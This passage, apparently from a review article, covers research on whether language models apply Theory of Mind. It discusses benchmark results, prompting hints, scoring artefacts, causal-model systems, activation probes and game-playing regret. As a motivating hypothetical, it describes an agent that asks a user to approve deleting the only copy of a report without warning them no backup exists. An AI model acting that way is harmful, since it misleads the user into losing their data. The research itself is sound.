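So the model predicted what somebody who had read the story would do. A child who points to Anne's box makes the same error, as does an agent that assumes its user knows there's no backup. Unlike them, GPT-4o could state that the neighbour was unaware, but it didn't use that fact when making the prediction.

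The low judgment scores may instead arise because models call any behaviour unreasonable once a story mentions something like mould or snakes. In every *SimpleToM* story the character is unaware of the problem, so the correct judgment is always "reasonable", and a model that did this would score close to zero whatever it assumed about Mary's knowledge. Results from the healthcare stories fit this explanation at least as well. In one, a sports therapist sells an athlete a cream without mentioning that it contains a banned substance. Models predicted behaviour better in stories of this kind, correctly expecting the athlete to buy the cream, but often judged the purchase unreasonable.

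The lack of well-informed characters also affects the mental-state scores, because "no" is always the right answer. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on those questions, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. A bias toward answering "no" would explain that more easily than an ability to infer mental states. This matters less for GPT-5, which also did well on short false-belief stories elsewhere. The researchers left out well-informed characters for the same reason that the Sally–Anne test needs a mistaken one, but including them as controls would have exposed these biases.

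### Hints

If a model can say that Mary is unaware but doesn't use that fact, a reminder might be enough to make it do so. The researchers tried several kinds of hint on three models. The mental-state reminder puts the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt before asking about behaviour or judgment. Other hints were instructions, either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or alongside the question.

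| Hint (scores: behaviour / judgment) | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3% | 58.2 / 10.0% | 67.0 / 24.9% |
| System prompt: consider everyone's mental state | 47.3 / 14.9% | 64.5 / 9.9% | 68.9 / 27.1% |
| System prompt: also consider who is aware of what | 68.6 / 20.5% | 83.3 / 15.4% | 88.9 / 52.2% |
| Think step by step | 62.8 / 39.2% | 57.2 / 35.2% | 77.2 / 39.4% |
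| Think step by step about who is aware of what | 87.4 / 86.7% | 87.5 / 79.9% | 92.7 / 77.8% |
| Reminder of the model's own answer | 82.8 / 42.2% | 89.5 / 25.8% | 96.9 / 84.1% |
| Reminder and steps about awareness | 93.5 / 94.7% | 94.9 / 90.7% | 96.9 / 96.5% |

General prompts to think more had mixed results, and Llama's behaviour score fell slightly. Prompts that mentioned awareness worked much better. In the snake story, GPT-4o switched to the right answer once the prompt asked it to consider what each person was aware of. A reminder consisting only of a sentence Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already produced raised its behaviour score by 30 points. The reminder helped the other two models' judgments much less, and these stayed below 50% until the prompt also asked for reasoning about awareness.

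Gu (2024), in *Applying theory of mind*, argues that a robust model should do well without such help, because in complex settings it must apply this reasoning whenever it is needed. Another drawback is the extra text the models generate. A bare answer takes about two tokens (word fragments that models read and write), while the three models wrote between 230 and 298 on average when given the prompt about awareness.

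A developer building an agent could automate this help by having the software ask the model whether the user knows that no backup exists, then including the answer in the prompt that asks whether the user will approve a deletion. That seems a sensible precaution, but somebody must first pick out the fact that matters, as the researchers did for the model in *SimpleToM* by asking about the mould. A real user is ignorant of countless things, most of which have no bearing on what they'll do next.

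### Missing capacity or unused competence

The hints offer evidence about why models fail. In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues compared two hypotheses. Models may lack some of the reasoning ability needed to get from a belief to a behaviour, or they may have the relevant social knowledge but not apply it reliably under ordinary conditions. The remedies differ because a missing ability would have to be built, while existing knowledge would only need to be drawn out.

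They tested three fairly small models that anyone can download: Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B from 2024, and GPT-oss-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025. Besides reminders, they tried a method of their own called belief-state test-time training, which briefly trains the model just before each question:

1. Choose a few other questions whose answers are known. For *SimpleToM* this was a single behaviour question from the same family of scenarios.
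2. Attach a small set of extra adjustable weights to the top quarter of the model's layers and leave the original weights fixed.
3. Adjust the extra weights in three small steps so that the correct answers become more probable.
4. Put the new question to the adjusted model, then reset the extra weights.

In the third step, the training minimises

−log( exp(*s*₊) / Σ exp(*s*ᵢ) )

averaged over the answered questions. Here *sᵢ* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to option *i*, *s*₊ is the value for the correct option, and the sum runs over all the options. The loss falls as the correct option becomes more probable relative to the others. As a comparison, they put the same answered question into the prompt as an example, without any training.

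| Help (scores: behaviour / judgment) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 / 26.2% | 50.7 / 74.0% | 69.6 / 3.1% |
| Reminder | 63.2 / 34.0% | 62.0 / 85.4% | 74.8 / 17.6% |
| Answered example in the prompt | 66.0 / 14.0% | 60.5 / 45.4% | 73.4 / 26.8% |
| Test-time training | 37.1 / 26.4% | 55.0 / 74.5% | 71.4 / 5.3% |
| Reminder and test-time training | 69.7 / 33.7% | 66.4 / 86.4% | 77.3 / 18.7% |

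Llama's behaviour score recovered most, rising by 40.8 points with the reminder and training together. The reminder alone accounts for 34.3 of those points, and training added the other 6.5. Judgment scores recovered much less. Llama's and GPT-oss's stayed below 50% with every kind of help, and the answered example lowered Llama's and Qwen's. That example was always a behaviour question, so it showed the models how to predict an action but not how to evaluate one.

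These gains lend some support to the second hypothesis because they show that ordinary testing understates what the models can do, but they don't show that the models had the understanding all along. Since every character in the benchmark is unaware, one answered example may teach a model to pick whichever action suits an ignorant person, without reasoning about anyone's beliefs. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that a model that recovers may not have had the knowledge beforehand, and that one that keeps failing may still be capable of the task.

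Their results on other benchmarks were mixed. On OpenToM, which uses longer stories, the gap ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points, and on DynToM, which follows characters through five scenes, Qwen scored 7.3 points higher on the applied questions. However, the "applied" questions in these two benchmarks are of a different kind. One OpenToM question, for instance, is whether someone who saw a scarf being taken out of a basket would think the basket is less full, and one DynToM question is how a belief changed over the five scenes. Neither example is about what the person will do, so a small gap on these benchmarks is little evidence of how well models predict behaviour.

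DynToM provides the best evidence for a missing ability. In one condition, the researchers gave the models a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for every scene. Qwen still scored only 42.2%, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss 14.5%, compared with about 14% for guessing. Even with the correct mental states, these models could not reliably reason about how the states changed.

### One model, two sets of scores

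Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B appear in both studies, with very different results on the same stories.

| Model and study | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, *SimpleToM* | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Saxena and colleagues | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, *SimpleToM* | 76.4% | 25.3% | 23.4% | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Saxena and colleagues | 83.4% | 50.7% | 74.0% | 21 |

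The most likely reason is the scoring. In *SimpleToM* the model answers with a letter, "(A)" or "(B)", and small models sometimes lean towards one letter regardless of content. This pulls the score towards 50% if the correct answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. That bias may fully explain Llama's 54.6% on judgment, and the researchers presume that the small models with scores near 50% were guessing.

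Saxena and colleagues score a model by how probable it finds the full text of each option, rather than by the letter it gives. They add up the logarithms of the probabilities of each option's tokens and count the more probable option as the answer. This avoids the bias towards particular letters but introduces a bias against longer options, because every additional token lowers the total. For example, an option of four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of 0.0625, while one of eight tokens with a probability of 0.6 each has only 0.017. Length can't account for Llama's low judgment score, however, since the correct option ("reasonable") is shorter than the wrong one ("not reasonable"). In that case, scoring the text seems to have revealed a real leaning towards the wrong option that scoring the letters had hidden.

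The two studies also worded their prompts differently, and *SimpleToM* used a variant of Llama labelled "Turbo", so scoring may not fully explain why their results differ. Qwen's judgment score differs by 50 points between the studies, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Both models have a sizeable gap under either method, but how large a small model's gap is depends heavily on how you measure it.

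### Are the questions fair?

The differences in scoring support a broader objection, that two-option questions about very short stories make the failure look worse than it is, because a forced choice turns a slight leaning into a total failure. If a model gave "report the mould" a probability of 51% in every story, it would score zero, and at 49% it would score 100%. That two-point difference in probability would barely affect an agent that weighs its options by probability.

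Half of the text in the stories is also about mould, and one of the two options mentions mould, which may lead the model to connect them. The judgment question also states that Mary paid for the crisps *and did not report the mould*, which implies that she considered reporting it. The researchers tried several other wordings on three leading models of 2024, and no score exceeded 30%. But the alternative questions they list all mention the action that the character didn't take, so the check doesn't rule this problem out.

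A few judgment items are debatable however they are worded. In one, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker who doesn't know about it invites him to a volleyball tournament, expecting him to accept enthusiastically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called this unreasonable, arguing that one shouldn't take a colleague's enthusiasm for granted, whatever one knows about his health. The official answer is "reasonable", but Claude's argument has some merit.

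The researchers collected human answers to the three questions on 50 of the stories. People's accuracy stayed high on all three, and it dropped much less from mental state to behaviour and judgment than the models' accuracy did. People saw the same two options and the same odd emphasis on mould, but weren't misled.

This comparison favours people on the behaviour questions. Crowd workers had already approved every story used, and about two thirds of the original stories had been dropped because someone disagreed with some part of them, so similar workers were unlikely to find the answers hard. The judgment questions are a fairer comparison, since nobody had filtered the stories by whether the character's action seemed reasonable. People's consistency on those questions is good evidence that they make sense, though 50 stories with one response per question is a small sample.

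With the reminder and the prompt about awareness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 97% on both applied questions, so the stories evidently contain what a model needs to answer them. The format probably makes the failure look larger than it is, particularly on judgment, but doesn't cause it. GPT-4o's reasoning about the snake would have been just as mistaken in an open-ended answer.

### Forecasting real conversations

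*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), a test built on real conversations, avoids some of these problems. Its dialogues come from counselling, emotional support, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. In the first half, a model reads part of a dialogue and picks the best description of the belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust of the person being counselled, supported or persuaded. In the second half, the model sees only a profile listing all six and must pick the real continuation from four candidates. Yadav and colleagues call the second task functional Theory of Mind. In the terms used here it is applied, because the model makes a prediction and takes no action of its own.

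GPT-5 scored between 93% and 95% on the first half and between 15% and 17% on the second, below the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the other 13 models had a similar drop. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, which scored 83% on counselling, 80% on emotional support and 87% on persuasion.

Most models did worse than chance, even though the profile includes a statement of what the speaker intends to do. The candidates may be part of the reason. The correct continuation is a transcript of real people talking, while GPT-4o wrote the three wrong ones to suit slightly different states of mind. A model biased toward tidy, machine-written dialogue would avoid the correct answer. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the wrong candidates with passages from unrelated dialogues, GPT-5's score on counselling rose from 15% to 95%. They conclude that the original candidates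 had forced models to reason about mental states instead of matching topics. But the swap may also have removed the difference between human and machine writing, so the higher score is consistent with either explanation.

On a sample of 100 items, restoring the withheld conversation raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 28% to 65%. GPT-5 scored only 22.5% even when given the whole conversation and the profile, so the missing conversation was not the main obstacle for every model.

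There is less human evidence than for *SimpleToM*. A professional counsellor answered all 20 sampled counselling items correctly, and one of the researchers got 16 right, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. But the 22 people who checked the items had often disagreed about the correct continuation, and only 34% of the counselling items were kept after filtering. Yadav and colleagues regard this as strict quality control. It also suggests that a profile of someone's mental state often doesn't determine what they will say next, and an agent talking to a real user can't discard the ambiguous cases.

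To test whether Gemini 3 Pro's skill could be passed on, the researchers gave its written reasoning to two weaker models, after masking any reference to the letter of the chosen option. The score of one of them, Mistral 24B, rose from 6% to 60% with Gemini's reasoning, but only to 7% with GPT-5's. Mistral may have applied Gemini's method. It could also have copied Gemini's choice, because the reasoning still described the content of the option Gemini preferred. Copying would produce the same pattern, because Gemini was usually right and GPT-5 usually wrong.

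Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026. The researchers ran only a side test on its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in which they changed the profile so that no continuation fitted and added "none of the above" as an option. The model chose that option in 93% to 99% of cases, and rarely chose it when a correct continuation was available. But noticing a contradiction is easier than forecasting. Mistral 24B scored 81% to 98% on the same side test and only 5% to 8% on the forecasting task.

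None of these three studies includes the leading models of December 2026. *SimpleToM* tests nothing newer than GPT-5, from August 2025, and the October 2026 experiments used small models released one or two years earlier. A model's age and general ability don't reliably indicate how well it will predict behaviour, since the best scores on behaviour come from a 2024 model and Gemini 3 Pro far outscored GPT-5 on the dialogues within months of GPT-5's release. A developer would have to run the test on the model in question, with and without a reminder, and add some stories in which Mary has seen the mould.

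## Whether a causal model of minds lies behind the predictions

A system could correctly predict in two different ways that Mary will pay for the mouldy crisps. It might use a causal model in which people's beliefs, their desires and the downsides of an action jointly determine what they do. In this model, Mary pays because she wants crisps and thinks these are fine. Or the system might have learned an association between cues and behaviour, such as that people in stories who carry shopping to a cashier usually pay.

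A learned association and a causal model can predict different responses in an unfamiliar situation, as with the email about the failed backup, and an agent's own action may create such a situation. Suppose that past users who opened the backup directory before a deletion nearly always approved it, because the backup was there and they were only checking. An agent that has learned this association will expect that showing the directory to the user whose folder has no backup makes approval more likely. But a causal model predicts that seeing the empty directory will change what the user believes and lead them to refuse.

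In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of software that predicts human movements from large datasets. It can predict where people with a certain history tend to go, but not where they would go if their beliefs changed.

### Fruit and films

Since a single right answer can't distinguish the two methods, a team at Yale looked for patterns across many answers. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* came out in February 2026, but the team ran its tests in November 2024 on a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. It sets three criteria:

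- **Coherence:** predictions combine beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way.
- **Abstractness:** the same principles apply when the setting changes.
- **Consistency:** the actions that the system predicts from mental states fit the mental states that it infers from actions.

A system can be abstract and consistent without thinking like a person. If it predicted that people walk towards fruit they dislike, and inferred that someone who walked to the apples dislikes apples, its prediction and inference would be consistent but wrong about people.

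ContainerWorld is a test made up of 243 prompts about Jason, who stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason likes at least one of the fruits. A sensible person would use the box unless they thought it held only fruit they disliked and the basket held something better. By that rule, Jason should walk to the basket in 36 cases. The researchers compared GPT-4o's answers with this rule and with simpler ones that ignore beliefs, desires or the effort of walking.

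A draft of *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* puts the agreement with the full rule at 87%. GPT-4o did better on coherence than this suggests, even though always answering "box" would score 85%. It answered "box" only 74% of the time. Together, these figures imply that it predicted Jason would go to the basket in 34 of the 36 cases where he should, and in 29 of the 207 where he shouldn't. The prompts varied the real contents of the containers independently of Jason's beliefs, so GPT-4o can't have got those 34 right by relying on the real contents.

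To test abstractness, the researchers built MovieWorld, in which every case from ContainerWorld has a logically equivalent counterpart with a matching answer. Alex is at a foreign film festival and speaks little of the local language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours, so he can't see both. Each film is action, romance or action-romance, and waiting takes the place of walking.

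Agreement with the rule fell to 60%. The same arithmetic shows that GPT-4o chose the later film for Alex in all 36 cases where he should wait, but also in 97 of the 207 where he shouldn't. All its errors were therefore cases where it had Alex wait when he shouldn't, as if he barely minded waiting ninety minutes.

The researchers also correlated GPT-4o's probabilities in the two worlds. A system that applied one abstract model to both should score close to 1.

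| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| The beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| The desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well. The paper concludes that GPT-4o has no abstract model of other minds.

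The two worlds are not exactly equivalent, however. Jason can take an apple from a box of apples and oranges, but Alex can't watch only the action half of an action-romance. If Alex dislikes romance, he might sensibly wait for a pure action film, but the rule counts this as a mistake. Someone who likes both genres might also wait for a film that combines them. These two cases could explain at most 36 of the 97 errors.

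The wording of the questions may explain some of the others. In *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, an earlier version of the study, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked which container a man *would* take fruit from, but which screening he *should* go to. "Should" invites advice, and good advice depends on what is really showing.

The very low correlation for desires is also weaker evidence than it looks. If Jason uses the nearby box and thinks it holds both fruits, he may like apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o's answer then depends on its default assumptions about people's taste in fruit, which need not match its assumptions about their taste in films.

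### Working backwards from an action

The third criterion, consistency, needs a way to calculate what a system *should* infer from an action, given how it predicts actions. Bayesian inverse planning provides one. It starts from a forward model of how people choose and asks which beliefs and desires would have made the observed action likely:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) · P(belief, desire)

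The last term is the prior, the probability of that belief and desire before anyone sees the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives a probability.

Suppose Jason walks past the box to the basket. He thinks that one container holds only apples and the other only oranges, and he likes only one of the two fruits. Assume that he walks past the box with probability 0.9 if he thinks it holds the fruit he dislikes, and 0.1 otherwise.

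| Jason thinks the box holds | He likes | Prior | Probability of crossing | Product | Probability after seeing him cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Apples | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Apples | Oranges | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Oranges | Apples | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Oranges | Oranges | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The walk makes it 90% likely that Jason thinks the box holds the fruit he doesn't want, but it doesn't show which fruit that is. If an observer then learns that he likes apples, the probability that he thinks the box holds oranges is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. The observer can also use the same forward model to predict what Jason would do in a situation that hasn't happened. If someone convinces him that the box holds apples, the probability that he crosses falls to 0.1.

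To test consistency, Muchovej and colleagues at Yale used GPT-4o's own predictions as the forward model, however odd they were. They applied the formula and compared the results with what GPT-4o inferred when asked directly. In ContainerWorld, the two did not correlate positively. In MovieWorld, the correlations were 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together.

GPT-4o might have linked its predictions and inferences in a way that doesn't follow Bayes' rule, so the team added a more lenient test. They took each mental state that GPT-4o had inferred from an observed action and checked whether GPT-4o predicted the same action when given that mental state.

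| Inference | Passed in ContainerWorld | Passed in MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Desires | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| Both together | 55.6% | 88.9% |

A mental state picked at random would pass about half the time, so two of the ContainerWorld scores are barely better than chance. (The scores for both together come from only 18 prompts in each world.) The paper's conclusion that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated is too strong for MovieWorld, where they agreed more than 80% of the time on every measure. Oddly, they agreed most in the world where GPT-4o followed the sensible rule least often.

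The team tested no other model. Their method needs the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer, which they couldn't get from some models, including Claude 3.5. They expected other language models to do about as badly, but nobody appears to have published ContainerWorld results for any model released in 2025 or 2026.

### Building the causal model separately

If a language model can't be relied on to keep its predictions and inferences consistent, a developer can have another program do that job. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, built a system that writes down an explicit causal model for each question and uses a language model only to fill in the parts:

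1. The language model extracts the observable facts from a story, such as who did what and when.
2. It proposes the smallest set of hidden mental states that might answer the question, and a few possible values for each.
3. It estimates each separate probability, such as how likely a person with this belief and goal is to take this action.
4. An ordinary calculation combines the estimates by Bayes' rule.
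5. If the answer is still too uncertain, the system adds another mental state or an earlier moment in the story and tries again.

The last step uses the score U = −H − αn, where n is the number of mental states in the model and α is a small penalty for each. The entropy H measures uncertainty about the answer. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely.

In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop, a monkey nibbles them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in an anniversary bouquet. The system must judge whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its starting model covered only the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believed, and it gave each answer a probability of 50%. The model's score was −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693, so the system added her goal and her action. These help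 because a florist is unlikely to put roses in the bouquet if she thinks they are damaged.

AutoToM, using GPT-4o (2024) to estimate probabilities, averaged 80.9% over five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. The researchers' hand-specified models did only slightly better, at 82.7%. AutoToM's largest gain over GPT-4o alone was on MMToM-QA, the benchmark about a person moving around a house, where it scored 75.5% compared with 44%.

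The causal model's contribution to this is hard to determine, because AutoToM also sorts the story into states and actions before it reasons. PDDL-MIND, which keeps a checked record of events and has no Bayesian step, reached 88.3% on MMToM-QA with GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues tested several simplified versions of AutoToM, but all kept the Bayesian step.

AutoToM's inferences follow from its predictions by construction, so it would pass the stricter consistency test, but the inferences can still be wrong. If the language model misjudges how much people mind waiting ninety minutes, the mistake will affect every inference the formula produces about what they want. Zhang and colleagues also report that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses or fails to identify a relevant mental state. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) divides the work in the same way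 and adds the relationship between two people to the causal model, since what someone does often depends on who they are with.

Doering and colleagues (November 2026) trained a neural network, not a language model, on simulated pedestrians walking between 24 places, such as classrooms and places to eat. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from past walks, then predicts the destination using only those estimates and the current walk. The researchers can therefore change an estimated belief or preference by hand and see how the prediction changes.

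They made these changes with half of the walk visible. Giving a pedestrian a preference for a different kind of place raised the predicted probability of going to such a place by 14 to 34 percentage points on average. Marking the true destination as closed usually lowered its probability, as it should, but the lost probability didn't reliably move to similar open places.

The network was much worse at inferring what pedestrians believed. Its F1 score for identifying places that they wrongly thought were closed was only 33%. F1 combines the share of such places that the network identified with the share of its identifications that were correct. When the researchers removed beliefs from the network, its accuracy in predicting destinations changed by less than one percentage point.

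So a predictor without any representation of belief can do almost as well on ordinary cases as one that has it. But it can't predict what would happen if the belief were different, which an agent needs to know before it tells someone something. The pedestrians are simulated, though. The researchers could train the network on beliefs only because they had assigned them, and nobody has such labels for real people.

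### Reading and editing a model's activations

Researchers can look for representations of beliefs inside a large language model, though the model doesn't label them. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some fact from those numbers.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that such probes of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, can classify a statement as true or false from a character's point of view, and separately from the point of view of someone who knows the whole story. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, found a similar separation in models that process video. The characters in the videos move around a small grid of rooms and can't see through closed doors.

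*Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its output, so finding a belief there doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers also need to change the activations and see whether the answers change. Both teams did this. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found changed the models' scores on Theory of Mind questions, and in Mistral and DeepSeek it did so even on kinds of question the probe had not been trained on.

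In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps in more detail, mainly in Llama-3-70B from 2024. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers copied some of the model's activations from a run on one story into a run on another.

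In one case, the first story's answer was tea, the first drink it mentioned. The second story mentioned beer and then coffee, and its answer was coffee. When the researchers copied activations from the later layers on the first story into the model's run on the second, it answered "tea". When they copied activations from the middle layers instead, it answered "beer", which was the answer to neither story. The middle layers evidently hold a pointer, something like "the first drink", and later layers look up which drink it refers to.

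The model handles visibility in a similar way. When Prakash and colleagues pasted in the activations for a sentence saying that one character can see the other, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink that the character would have seen. This is good evidence that Llama-3-70B uses a systematic procedure for tracking who knows what. But the researchers ran each experiment on 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, and the stories stated outright who could see whom.

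The procedure may not be specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues found components in Qwen2.5-14B that respond to out-of-date photographs as well as to false beliefs. The same components also work on problems that involve no people or ordinary language. They are in the middle layers, and a separate group in later layers retrieves the answer. The study does not rule out additional components that handle only beliefs.

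Other findings help explain why models can recognise a belief but fail to use it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's representation of the full truth is fairly stable, while its representation of someone else's belief shifts when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that models represent what a speaker intends more reliably than they act on it.

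A probe shows that a belief can be read from a language model, and an edit shows that the language model uses the belief to answer a question. Neither shows a causal model of behaviour, in which beliefs must also combine with desires and costs. To test for that, researchers could change a belief about two fruits inside a language model and check whether the predicted action changes for a character who likes only apples but not for one who likes both fruits. Doering and colleagues made edits of roughly this kind, but in a network they had designed for the purpose.

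### Does inconsistency show that there is no theory?

The Yale team's argument is roughly that a theory of mind is a single causal model used both to predict actions and to explain them. Anyone who uses such a model will give matching answers to equivalent problems, and their explanations will fit their predictions. GPT-4o's answers don't match, so the team concludes that it has no such theory, regardless of its scores on other tests.

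One reply is that people are inconsistent too. The Yale study compared GPT-4o with a set of rules and reported no human scores, so nobody knows how closely people's answers in the two worlds would agree. Strachan and colleagues gave people variations like Ullman's, and people failed half of them. People also solve a logic puzzle far more easily when it is about under-age drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers, though the logic is the same.

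It isn't clear that people use a theory of mind to predict one another's behaviour. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that people may instead simulate others using their own decision-making, or read mental states directly from visible cues. They separate three claims that researchers often conflate: that a model gives the same answers as people, that it computes them in the same way, and that this computation uses a theory of how minds cause behaviour.

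The reply is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4o's inconsistency makes it worse than people, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that GPT-4o has a theory. Many psychologists took the puzzle about drinkers as evidence that people don't apply one abstract rule of logic to everything. The parallel conclusion would be that neither people nor GPT-4o always use a single model of minds.

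A better objection is that a system can have a single causal model of minds and still give inconsistent answers, because it misreads a prompt or has no chance to reason before answering. GPT-4o had to answer in a fixed format without writing out its reasoning. Prompting models to reason about who knew what made a large difference on *SimpleToM*, and it might have made a large difference here too.

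The results rule out that a single causal model of minds reliably governed GPT-4o's answers in 2024 under those conditions. They don't rule out several narrower models, each covering some situations. The Yale team thought the consistency results counted against this possibility, but GPT-4o's answers within MovieWorld were fairly consistent with one another. Several narrower models could also explain how a system like OpenAI's o3 can persuade people without planning Theory of Mind. They would serve an agent well in situations like those the language model had learned from, but no one could tell in advance which of them, if any, applied to a user looking at an empty backup directory.

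## Choosing an action that fits what the other person knows

An agent lacks functional Theory of Mind if it doesn't adapt its actions to its predictions. For example, it might predict that its user will approve deleting the only copy of a report, yet ask for approval without warning them that no other copy exists. This failure differs from the one in *SimpleToM*, where models only answer questions about what Mary will do, although Yadav and colleagues describe those models as failing to *act* on the mental states they track.

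### Predicting rock, not playing paper

Riemer and colleagues introduced the term after an odd result in their Rock, Paper, Scissors games against an opponent that always plays the same move. When that move was rock, language models could predict it after a few rounds, but they kept choosing rock, paper and scissors about equally often.

The latest version of the paper, from June 2025, measures this with regret, the average shortfall from the best possible play:

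(1/T) Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the reward the model earned in round t, and r*ₜ is what the best strategy would have earned. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so always playing paper earns 1 a round. Random play earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1. The researchers also calculated the regret each model would have had if it had always played the best reply to its own prediction.

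| Player | Moves predicted | Regret | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that counts past moves | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B (2023) | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat (2023) | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (2023) | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (2025) | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama-2 70B predicted its opponent's moves almost as well as the counting program, but it played only slightly better than a random program. Choosing each move with equal probability is the textbook strategy for this game because no opponent can exploit it. It is sensible against a stranger, but a poor choice against an opponent who has just played rock ten times in a row.

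The prediction scores are probably too high, though. The researchers took them from the model's next-word probabilities after a record of the game, and after a long run of rocks the most likely next word is "rock", whether or not the model represents an opponent. When they instead asked Mixtral for its prediction, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. With step-by-step reasoning it fell to 33.5%, no better than guessing, yet Mixtral then played better than those predictions would have allowed.

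In a cleaner test, Llama-3 70B (2024) was told what the opponent was about to play, so it did not have to predict the move. Its regret was still 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward. The counting program had lower regret than both, without knowing the payoffs or the opponent's habit in advance. The same happened in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different options, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray.

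When the researchers removed the past rounds from the prompt, Llama-3's regret at Rock, Paper, Scissors rose to 1.275, worse than random play, even though the prompt still stated the opponent's move. Removing the payoffs instead left its regret at 0.103. Llama-3 seems to have been repeating moves that had won before rather than working out which move would beat the opponent's.

The last model in the table, a small reasoning model, shows the opposite pattern: it played slightly better than the counting program but predicted far worse. It did much worse against some partners whose moves depended on its own previous move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it predicted 88.9% of one such partner's moves but had a regret of 4.789, compared with 0.248 for the counting program. Each move against such a partner changes the partner's next response, so a reply that works well for one round can lead to a worse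 result over the whole game.

Even for an agent that always acts on its predictions, more accurate predictions don't always lead to better results, because some errors don't affect the choice. In the folder example, losing the report is a loss of 100 units, and a warning adds a loss of 1 unit but lowers the chance of approval to 5%. If the user would approve the request without a warning with probability *p*, the expected loss is 100*p* without a warning and 6 with one, so the agent should warn whenever *p* is above 0.06. An agent that predicts 0.30 when *p* is 0.86 is off by 56 percentage points but still warns, while one that predicts 0.05 when *p* is 0.08 is off by only three points and wrongly leaves the warning out.

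### Users who are wrong about the task

Suppose a programmer sees the error message "ModuleNotFoundError", concludes that a package is missing and asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but in a different Python environment from the one the program is running in. An agent that follows the request literally will reinstall the package, and the error will come back.

*BASIS*, which first appeared in February 2026 as *Beyond Words*, has 390 cases like this one, drawn from software, education, culture and personal preferences. The agent must infer what the user believes and what background they have, then propose a solution to the real problem. In one condition, the models did these tasks in separate calls, and the prompt for the solution didn't mention the user's beliefs. In another, they worked from a single prompt with instructions to infer the user's belief and background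 and use both in the solution. A third condition added ten turns of earlier interaction. Qwen3.8-27B marked the solutions against a checklist and agreed with human markers on 83% of a sample.

| Solution score, averaged over the four subjects | Separate calls | Prompt to use the user's belief | The same prompt and ten earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
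| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
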